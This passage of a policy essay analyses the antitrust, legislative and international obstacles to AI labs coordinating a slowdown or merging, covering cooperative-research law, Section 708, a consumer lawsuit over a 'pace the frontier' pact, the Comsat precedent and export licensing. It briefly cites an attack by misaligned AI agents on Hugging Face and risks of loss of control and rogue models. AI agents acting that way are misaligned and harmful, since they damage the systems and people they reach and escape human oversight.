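If OpenAI gave up frontier training in exchange for a share of Anthropic's profits, the deal would look uncomfortably similar. OpenAI would be safer if it stopped frontier training first and later sold its spare computing power under ordinary contracts that left it free to compete again. But Anthropic would then have no assurance that OpenAI would not resume it.

### Three existing routes

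The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would be the law best suited to a joint research body. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when American companies feared that antitrust suits would stop them from doing research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a qualifying venture by contract. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

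Suppose ten million people paid $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a court found that an unlawful agreement had made the service 10 per cent less valuable for six months. The subscribers' loss would be $120 million, which the court would normally triple to $360 million in damages. The act would limit damages to the original $120 million. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could afford either sum. They have more to fear from an injunction that ended the venture, and the act would not prevent one.

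The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, testing and production, which is broad enough for training an AI model. But it excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what the members sell. It also excludes most promises to stay out of other research, unless the venture needs them to protect its confidential information or results. The act would therefore help the labs build a joint model, but it would give little protection to their promise not to race against it.

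Felstead suggests amending the act to allow temporary pauses that are open to review and tied to a specific danger. A 2004 amendment already extends some protection to bodies that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part. The amendment might therefore protect the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and only if the authority followed the act's rules on openness and balance.

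The labs could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or warn that it might sue. These reviews often take months, but Singh notes that the department worked much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it told medical suppliers cooperating on protective equipment and medicines that it did not intend to challenge them.

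A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so labs have to ask before they start. A letter would suit a joint safety project with clear limits on what the labs could tell each other. It would give too little protection to a frontier lab costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because a customer could still sue.

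Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, and the Trump administration used it in 2025 to bring nuclear fuel companies together.

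The government controls the process closely. An official must find that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness and certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must then consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Federal officials sponsor and supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

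A joint lab with a security purpose, such as protecting model weights from theft or developing defences against rogue models, could fit these rules. A slowdown would be harder to fit, because the act exists to help the country produce what it needs for defence, and a pacing agreement would have American companies produce less of a technology that the government considers vital to national security. Officials could argue that a model nobody can control is itself a threat to defence, but they would first have to be convinced of that themselves.

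### Amodei's essay and the lawsuit that followed

Amodei (2026) made these questions public on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do once they became more capable. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders check, but he did not want them to stop training models.

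Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if the others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

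He asked for less than many of his critics assumed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. That waiver would not automatically cover any agreement that followed from the conversations, and it would certainly not cover a merger.

Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By then Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all publicly supported a slower pace.

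On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI subscriptions. These customers could be paying for models that improve more slowly than they would in a competitive market. The plaintiffs seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

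Stan reports that the plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under a per se rule they wouldn't need to.

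The companies can hardly deny their executives' statements, but they have several good answers. Nobody named a speed, a date or a model to delay. Musk's "Dario is right" is weak evidence that SpaceX accepted a contract. Altman's refusal to wait could mean that OpenAI planned to act alone. The request for a waiver cannot itself be illegal, because the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together since 1961, even for laws that reduce competition.

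Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were talking directly. Yet OpenAI announced at about the same time that the three labs were working on a standards body, which is a lawful reason to talk. To get much further, the plaintiffs probably need evidence that those talks also covered training or release schedules. If the judge lets the case proceed, they can look for that evidence by demanding the companies' internal messages.

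The pauses since then could help either side. OpenAI's temporary halt in September and Anthropic's delay in November are the kind of conduct the plaintiffs expected, but each company gave its own safety reasons. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would otherwise have been. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reported on 3 October that the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class.

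Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. A lab's lawyers now know that a plaintiff may quote any public remark about slowing down together, and a joint research body would produce much more material to quote than a few essays and social media posts.

### An exemption in Congress and doubts in the administration

Congress had begun working on an exemption before Amodei published his essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The proposal is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. When the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint, they pointed out that Congress had enacted no exemption.

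The usual template for a narrow exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and help each other deal with them. The act expressly does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange plans for future competition. A similar AI exemption would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a dangerous behaviour it had found in a model, or explain how to stop it, but would not let the two companies agree on when to train their next models.

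The Law Reform Institute, whose work Felstead describes, drafted a somewhat broader version in 2025. It would protect "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate the risk. "Assistance" could reasonably include lending another lab researchers or computing power for safety tests. A lawyer might try to stretch it to include a pause by arguing that stopping helps reduce the risk. But courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so Congress would have to mention pauses explicitly to protect them.

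The Trump administration has been more suspicious than enthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has expressed doubts about one, and the administration has talked of "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. It seems to prefer the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

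The companies could not safely rely on White House support instead of an exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant immunity in a way Congress had not authorised.

Anthropic denies that it wants to hold back smaller competitors. It supported California's AI safety law, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, and it wants pacing to slow only the most advanced models while others catch up, which would shrink its lead. The accusation that leading labs are protecting their lead from competitors applies much more to a joint research body, because the leaders would pool their researchers and chips and could move further ahead of everyone else.

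### Whether the labs need an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. Some thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One preferred direct regulation of AI, and another suggested a standards body.

These experts are probably right about the easier cases. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without any exemption, and Felstead thinks most joint testing and incident reporting would survive the rule of reason. But companies may not want to spend years in court proving that their cooperation is legal. One of the Chamber's experts asked the agencies for prompt answers.

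Under guidelines the agencies issued in 2000, they would normally not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could closely match it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Three leading labs would be far above the 20 per cent limit. They might be able to cite three outside efforts, such as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, but doing so would undercut their safety argument, just as it would in a merger trial.

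New guidelines could explain what safety information competitors may share and when the agencies would apply the rule of reason, but they could give the labs little assurance that a pause would be legal. One expert on the Chamber's panel objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh a loss of competition against greater safety, and that the engineers' case may forbid them to do so. Private plaintiffs could also ignore the guidelines, as those in *Buist* presumably would.

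The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for the kind of cooperation that most alarms its opponents. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism with conditions against ordinary collusion, not a general exemption from antitrust law for the labs. At least one of the Chamber's experts was willing to accept an exemption for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without clear rules.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman's statement that OpenAI would go ahead without an exemption gives this view some support, because it suggests the company's lawyers thought at least some cooperation was already legal. But it doesn't show that every kind was. The labs could lawfully write testing standards together and still need an exemption to agree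 on a pace.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. The objection would hold even if Amodei were sincere, since an agreement on pace would affect millions of people who had no say in it.

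By November Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI more generally. Felstead had recommended a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds as the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also answer much of Karpf's objection, since Congress would set the pace instead of the labs.

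### How much each proposal would protect

A law that slowed every lab would not permit the labs to combine their research. The table compares how each route could affect three kinds of cooperation.

| Route | Joint research body | Agreement to slow down | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative research act** | Rule of reason and lower damages, but little protection for a ban on outside research | Little or none | No exemption |
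| **Business review letter** | Reassurance from the Justice Department only | Possible, but a favourable answer is unlikely | No substitute for merger review |
| **Section 708 agreement** | Strong protection if the government sponsors it for national defence | Possible in principle, but politically difficult | A poor fit, since the protection is temporary |
| **New agency guidelines** | Clearer rules, but no immunity | Perhaps the rule of reason, if courts agree | None |
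| **Exemption for threat information** | Covers safety warnings and fixes, not joint training | None | None |
| **Amodei's waiver** | Covers some safety conversations | Covers talks, but not necessarily the resulting agreement | None |
| **Legal speed limits** | None | Makes a private agreement largely unnecessary | None |

Among existing laws, Section 708 would go furthest toward allowing a joint research body. Its protection would probably have to cover the members' promise not to train rival models. The government would also have to renew the agreement every five years, which would give officials a regular chance to change the terms but make it risky for the labs to close their own research departments.

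No proposal in the 2026 debate would exempt a full merger. Antitrust exemptions often apply to merger law as well as to Section 1, but only for the conduct they describe, so an exemption for sharing threat information would not cover buying a competitor. Congress would have to authorise the merger specifically, perhaps through a statute creating a single developer.

The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 is a precedent for cooperation short of a merger. It lets two competing newspapers combine their printing, advertising sales and pricing if one of them is in danger of failing and the attorney general consents. They must keep their newsrooms independent, because Congress wanted readers to have more than one editorial voice. A similar law for AI could let the labs train models together under government supervision while remaining separate companies. The equivalent of independent newsrooms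 might be independent safety teams, each with the power to publish its findings.

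## What governments would have to do

Governments could let the labs merge by doing very little. Competition authorities would approve the deal or decline to sue, and foreign investment reviewers would let it through. This would create one very large company, free to set its own prices, while everyone outside it kept racing. But Altman described a joint lab that supplies models to cooperating countries. For that lab to end the race as well, governments would have to restrict rival frontier training, guarantee access, send in inspectors, license exports and reach agreements with each other, none of which the labs can do by contract.

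### An act of Congress for a single developer

Congress has created a single company for a new technology before. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* led to Comsat, the company that represented the United States in Intelsat. Joseph Pelton, who worked at Comsat in the 1960s, describes the argument over its ownership in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025). Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, while Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead. President Kennedy's compromise, a private company under public supervision, passed after Kefauver's filibuster ended.

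Congress chartered Comsat to keep AT&T, which already had a monopoly on the telephone business, from dominating satellites too (The Washington Times, 2000). Kennedy (1962), in *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, promised that no single company or group would be able to dominate the new corporation. A law for a merged AI lab would have the same aim, but it would be harder to achieve because the companies Congress wanted to restrain would be the ones merging.

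The act required both Comsat and its owners to obey the antitrust laws. Comsat needed no exemption in 1962 because Congress was setting up a new company, not combining competitors. An AI law would have to permit the merger itself under both state and federal law, but it could leave the merged lab open to antitrust suits over its later conduct, such as buying up chips to keep them from a start-up.

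Congress would also need to define any immunity precisely. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that PanAmSat, a private competitor, could not sue Comsat under antitrust law over Comsat's actions as the American representative in Intelsat. Congress narrowed this protection in the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act, so that Comsat was immune only when it carried out a "specific, written instruction" from the US government. The same rule would suit a merged lab, because officials would have to sign any order that harmed competitors.

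The 1962 act reserved half of Comsat's shares for telecommunications companies and capped their combined holding at that half. No other shareholder could own more than 10 per cent, and foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the other half. museum.tv's *Communications Satellite Corporation* names AT&T, ITT and Western Union among the corporate owners.

A 10 per cent limit would be very disruptive for a merged lab. If DeepMind were worth $1 trillion, Alphabet would own 30.6 per cent of the merged company, counting its Anthropic shares. To get down to 10 per cent, it would have to sell stock worth about $770 billion, more than eight times what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November's public offering. Congress would probably have to give Alphabet years to sell, or let it keep the shares without most of their voting rights.

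Comsat had 15 directors. The telecommunications companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No telecommunications company could vote for more than three candidates, however many shares it owned. The president's three directors could learn what the company was doing and object, but they could not stop it. For frontier AI, Congress might want public directors who could veto a dangerous training run or release.

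Giving the government most of the seats would create other problems. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment like any part of the government, mainly because the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A merged lab with a board like Amtrak's might have to defend its rules on what users could ask its models as government restrictions on speech. A government majority would also give a president direct control over the most powerful AI in the country, which is the danger that divided control is meant to prevent.

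The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated Comsat's prices and made sure that every authorised telecommunications company could use the satellites on fair terms. A merged lab would need a similar regulator, but one that didn't set prices in the usual way. Pelton notes that American regulators generally let monopolies earn a percentage of what they had invested. With an allowed return of 10 per cent, an AI lab could raise its yearly profit from $10 billion to $20 billion by doubling its investment in data centres from $100 billion to $200 billion. The rule would reward the lab for expanding, when the point of the merger was to let it slow down. A cap on prices would avoid this.

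The FCC's power over additions to the satellite system would be more useful. Comsat could not make substantial additions unless the FCC found that the public interest required them. Congress could apply the same rule to large training runs, so that the lab would have to justify going ahead, rather than the regulator having to prove that the lab should stop. The FCC could also order additions that Comsat had not planned. An AI regulator with that power could make the lab speed up, so Congress would have to decide whether to grant it.

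Governments would need new rules for safety inspection, because satellites, which do little harm on the ground when they fail, offer little precedent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei compares this system to aviation safety and designed it for an industry of several companies. With only one developer, inspectors would have no rival model to compare against. Officials would also be under great pressure to approve each release, because blocking it would leave customers with no other new frontier model to buy.

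The law would also have to settle who pays when a model causes harm. Under the 1962 act, the attorney general could ask a court to stop Comsat from breaking the rules, but this would not compensate anyone. For nuclear power, Congress limits what companies owe after an accident and in return makes them carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. A similar limit might help a merged lab find insurers, but it would also give the lab less reason to be careful.

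The 1962 act that created Comsat had no end date. Congress reserved the right to repeal or change it, and did so 38 years later. An AI law could expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, as agreements under Section 708 do. But Congress would have to decide in advance who would keep the model weights if the law expired. Otherwise, the merged lab could warn that expiry would cause chaos. Alternatively, the law could end when a regulator found that separate labs could compete safely. The ORBIT Act similarly provided that part of the 1962 act would lapse, according to the U.S. Code (2004), once the FCC ruled that Intelsat had become private in a way that met Congress's conditions.

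The Comsat model's biggest gap is that it did not stop anyone from racing. Congress expressly allowed for more satellite systems if the national interest required them. An AI law would have to ban unlicensed frontier training, define the threshold for what counts as frontier, and give officials the power to find and shut down unlicensed projects. Meta and SpaceX would fight this much harder than they would fight a merger, because it would close their own frontier labs.

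### Patents, bombs and satellites

Comsat was a compromise between private control and public ownership. The government pooled technology faster during the two world wars, by pushing companies into a patent agreement in one and running the project itself in the other.

| | Aircraft patent pool | Manhattan Project | Comsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | 1917 | 1942 | 1962 |
| **What it pooled** | The right to use aircraft patents | Scientists, factories and research | American investment in satellites and access to them |
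| **Who controlled it** | An association of manufacturers, on terms that the government had pressed for | The US Army | A mixed board, under FCC regulation |
| **What the firms received** | Royalties and military orders | Their costs, usually with a fee | Up to half the shares and six board seats |
| **How it ended** | The Justice Department had it dissolved in 1975 | A civilian commission took over in 1947 | Congress ended its privileges in 2000 and Lockheed Martin bought it |

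In 1917 the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held patents that made it hard for anyone else to build aircraft as the United States was entering the First World War. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* describes how a government committee on aeronautics got them to cooperate. Wright-Martin wanted a 5 per cent royalty, and the committee offered 1.25 per cent. The committee could promise large orders if the companies agreed and threaten to take the patents if they refused. They accepted in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

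The pool soon included nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, and critics attacked it from the beginning. The attorney general gave his opinion in 1917 that it was legal, but his successors sued decades later and a court found that it had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. AI labs that merged relying on a friendly official's opinion would be taking the same risk.

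The government could use the same mixture of orders and threats on AI labs, and this would require much less from Congress than a merger. But the aircraft makers pooled their patents so they could all build more planes, and they remained competitors. A similar pool among AI labs could spread safety techniques quickly. If it also spread training methods, the other members would catch up with the leader and the race would become closer.

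In the Manhattan Project, the government did not have to persuade companies to share the work because it owned it. The Army employed around 130,000 people at the peak and spent about $2 billion, mostly without telling Congress what the money was for. A government could hardly buy the frontier labs that quietly, because they would be worth $3.75 trillion if DeepMind is valued at $1 trillion. That is about half of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government seized the labs instead, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. The president would also need authority from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own, even during the Korean War.

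The bomb was also a single product with one customer, whereas AI labs have hundreds of millions of users who would still expect service the day after a takeover. The Manhattan Project also didn't protect its lead well. Soviet spies copied the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

Comsat lasted longer and ended peacefully, but its safeguards against domination did not survive. Lockheed bought 49 per cent of the company and then, as The Washington Times reported, spent a year lobbying Congress to change the law that barred it from buying the rest. The FCC confirmed that the ORBIT Act had removed the ownership limits, and in August 2000 Lockheed paid about $790 million in shares for the remaining 51 per cent, according to Marine Link's *Lockheed Martin, Comsat Combination Completed* (2000). Sixteen months later, it announced that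 it would leave the business. COMARA's *The World Since COMSAT* (2020) lists Intelsat, Viasat and BT among the eventual owners of the pieces.

This did little harm, because by 2000 customers had other satellite companies to choose from. If one company or investor could lobby its way into owning the only frontier AI lab, the result would be close to the single winner that Altman called terrible. Congress can promise not to change the rules, but it can't bind a later Congress.

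### Approval outside the United States

An act of Congress would not change foreign merger law. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China each review mergers between American companies that do enough business in their territory.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main thresholds** | Combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for each of two companies | UK sales above £100 million for the company being bought, or a combined share of at least 25 per cent of a market | Combined worldwide sales above 12 billion yuan, and Chinese sales above 800 million yuan for each of two companies |
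| **Deals below the thresholds** | Member states with power over the deal can refer it to the European Commission | A further test covers purchases by companies that already have a third of a market | The regulator can demand a filing if it suspects harm |
| **Whether the companies must wait** | Yes | No, but the regulator can order them to stay separate | Yes |

The European Commission would almost certainly have jurisdiction, since OpenAI and Alphabet alone should exceed its thresholds. It asks whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, which is close to the American test. Its first investigation takes 25 working days and a full one usually takes 90 more, but it can pause the deadline if the companies are slow to answer questions. A company that closes a deal without permission risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales.

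A joint venture might face a different process. The Commission treats a joint venture as a merger only if it operates like an independent business. A research body that worked only for its owners would come under the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Joint research can be automatically exempt, but competitors with a combined market share above 25% generally cannot use the exemption. The labs would have to assess for themselves whether their agreement was legal, and there would be no deadline after which they could feel safe.

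In Britain, companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal, but it can open an investigation up to four months after the deal becomes public. The labs could not avoid these authorities by moving staff instead of buying companies. When Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI start-up, in 2024, the CMA treated the hiring as a merger but allowed it. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but had to drop the case after the EU's highest court ruled that member states could refer deals to the Commission only if their own laws let them review those deals. Several countries, including Italy, have since used or acquired powers to call in small deals for review. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, which approved it.

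China's rules are the least predictable. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so Alphabet may be the only one of the three with enough Chinese sales to count, and the merger could fall below the filing thresholds. But the regulator can demand a filing anyway. It told Qualcomm to notify its purchase of Autotalks, a small Israeli chip company, and in October 2025 it opened an investigation into Qualcomm over the deal. Chinese law also lets the regulator consider a merger's effect on national economic development, so it could object to one designed to keep American AI ahead.

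One regulator's refusal can stop a worldwide deal. The European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, after the American authorities had agreed to allow it. Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion bid for the Dutch chip maker NXP in 2018 because China had not approved it in time. When the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023, Microsoft saved the deal by selling some streaming rights to a competitor. To save their merger this way, the labs would have to give up part of their frontier research.

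The labs would be hurt much more if the EU refused to approve the merger than if China did. Giving up European customers would mean enormous losses, and Alphabet would have to abandon much of its search business. The labs have less to lose in China, though Alphabet sells advertising to Chinese exporters and depends on Asian factories for its devices. They could close the merger without China's approval, but that would be a poor start to negotiations over whether China would join or respect an international project.

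Washington could press other governments to approve the merger. In 1997 it warned the EU against blocking Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas, and the EU allowed the deal after Boeing gave up exclusive contracts with three airlines. European governments would probably want more for approving an AI monopoly, such as guaranteed access to its models. British ministers can legally approve a merger that harms competition if they think it serves the public good. Despite competition concerns, they let Lloyds take over HBOS, a failing bank, in 2008 to protect the financial system. EU member states can add security conditions to a merger but cannot overrule the Commission when it blocks one.

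Foreign-investment review would apply mainly to DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain's National Security and Investment Act can require a buyer to get approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in a sensitive sector, including AI. A purchase made without the required approval is void. Ministers could approve the deal on the condition that DeepMind's researchers and a copy of its models stayed in Britain. In the EU, member states could screen any local subsidiaries that changed hands, and the Commission could examine whether American government money distorted the deal.

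The United States would have little reason to screen a merger of three American companies for foreign investment, unless the merger gave an overseas investor control or special access. If partner governments wanted shares in the joint lab, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States would review their ownership. Because an international project would be meant to create that ownership, Congress would have to approve it in law or exempt it from review.

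### Supplying cooperating countries

The joint lab could not reliably promise models to cooperating countries while American export rules could cut them off overnight, as they did to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes how the government used export controls to prevent "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Anthropic's most capable models. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

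A partner country that had closed its own frontier labs would have had nothing comparable to use during those 18 days. It would reasonably demand a promise that access could stop only for stated reasons, after notice and with a right of appeal, except in an emergency. The rule against foreign employees would damage a joint lab even more. OpenAI's researchers could not share controlled technology with DeepMind's in London without permission, because American law treats this as an export even within one company.

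Congress or the Commerce Department would need to create a standing licence for the merged lab's staff and for partner countries. The Biden administration wrote a similar scheme into a rule in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, with easier treatment for 18 close allies, and limited the chips that most other countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

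The licence would have to distinguish between using a model and holding its weights. Most partners could make do with access through the lab's servers. A partner that wanted its own copy would need secure data centres, screened staff and a way to prove that nobody had copied the weights. Some governments might insist on having a copy for their armed forces and intelligence services.

American nuclear exports offer a better template for the agreements than CERN. Before the United States supplies a country with major nuclear equipment or fuel, the two governments must sign an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The partner accepts international inspections and promises not to use the technology for weapons, and not to pass it on or enrich the fuel without American consent. Congress has time to review each agreement and can pass a law to block it. A partner in an AI project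 could similarly promise not to train a rival frontier model, pass the weights to anyone else or use its access to help a third country copy the models.

Separate agreements would be quicker than a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. They might also give the United States more control, so partners may refuse them. When the United States first planned satellite links abroad, it expected Comsat to make deals with one country at a time. Pelton recounts that European countries negotiated as a group and insisted on an international organisation. They got two agreements, one signed by governments and the other by the companies or public agencies that would run the service. An AI project could use the same structure, with governments agreeing on safety and access while the merged lab and its foreign partners signed the commercial contract.

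If the aim were to prevent a race, the most important partners would be countries that could start a rival lab or stop the joint lab from getting chips. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. The project would have to include all three, whatever the US government thought of their other policies. Countries with less to offer might have to accept inspections and pay for access, or they might receive access as aid.

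Amodei instead proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, share intelligence and defend each other against hostile AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, so some of the Gulf states that now invest heavily in American AI couldn't join unless their governments changed. Other countries could join later if they accepted the coalition's standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The plan doesn't merge the labs, so it could provide the allies and export rules that a joint lab would need while several companies kept competing inside the coalition.

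Amodei worries that advanced AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and wants checks on both. A single lab that supplied a whole alliance would make those checks harder to maintain, since the country that controlled it could threaten to cut off an ally during any dispute, even one over trade.

Excluded states could respond in several ways. They could use open-weight models, which are weaker but can't be withdrawn, or train imitations of the joint lab's models on answers obtained through a member country. They could try to steal the lab's weights or hire its staff. China could restrict exports of the rare earths that chip and electronics makers need, as it did in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, which could supply models to countries that the American project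 turned away.

Partners can break away too. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The British government built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An AI partner that lost access could do the same, starting with researchers who knew how the joint lab worked. A treaty would need to deter withdrawal by the United States as well as by its partners. Otherwise, the partners would have good reason to keep national labs in reserve.

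### Where Washington stands

The Trump administration has so far increased its influence over individual labs without trying to combine them. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But the same month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI later limited the release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

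Conner's article also explains why companies cannot yet promise models to partner countries. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A foreign government could hardly give up its own frontier research in exchange for access that an unpublished American rule might already forbid.

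The June intervention also shows that this kind of control can depend on whether officials trust a company. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response to concerns about its new model had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials may have had good safety reasons for intervening. But if a company can lose its main product because officials no longer trust it, the law for a merged lab would need to set clear grounds for intervention and give the lab a quick way to challenge it in court.

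On 4 October, the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also lists Scott Kupor and the defence undersecretary Emil Michael among its leaders. Ferguson's role matters because the FTC might have to review a merger.

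The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Stan, citing a Bloomberg report, says the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force is also supposed to keep regulation from going too far.

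According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Michael is building the system through which each company would report incidents, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Both measures assume that the labs stay separate. They would support an inspectorate, the first of Altman's three paths, though a weak one without international powers.

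Michael would also be an awkward ally for a merger that included Anthropic. The Defense Department persuaded the FTC to accept United Launch Alliance, and a merged AI lab would want the same support. But *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier. In the interview it draws on, The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate With Government*, he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative labs. The government can threaten separate companies one at a time, and officials who value that power may not want a single lab that the country cannot do without.

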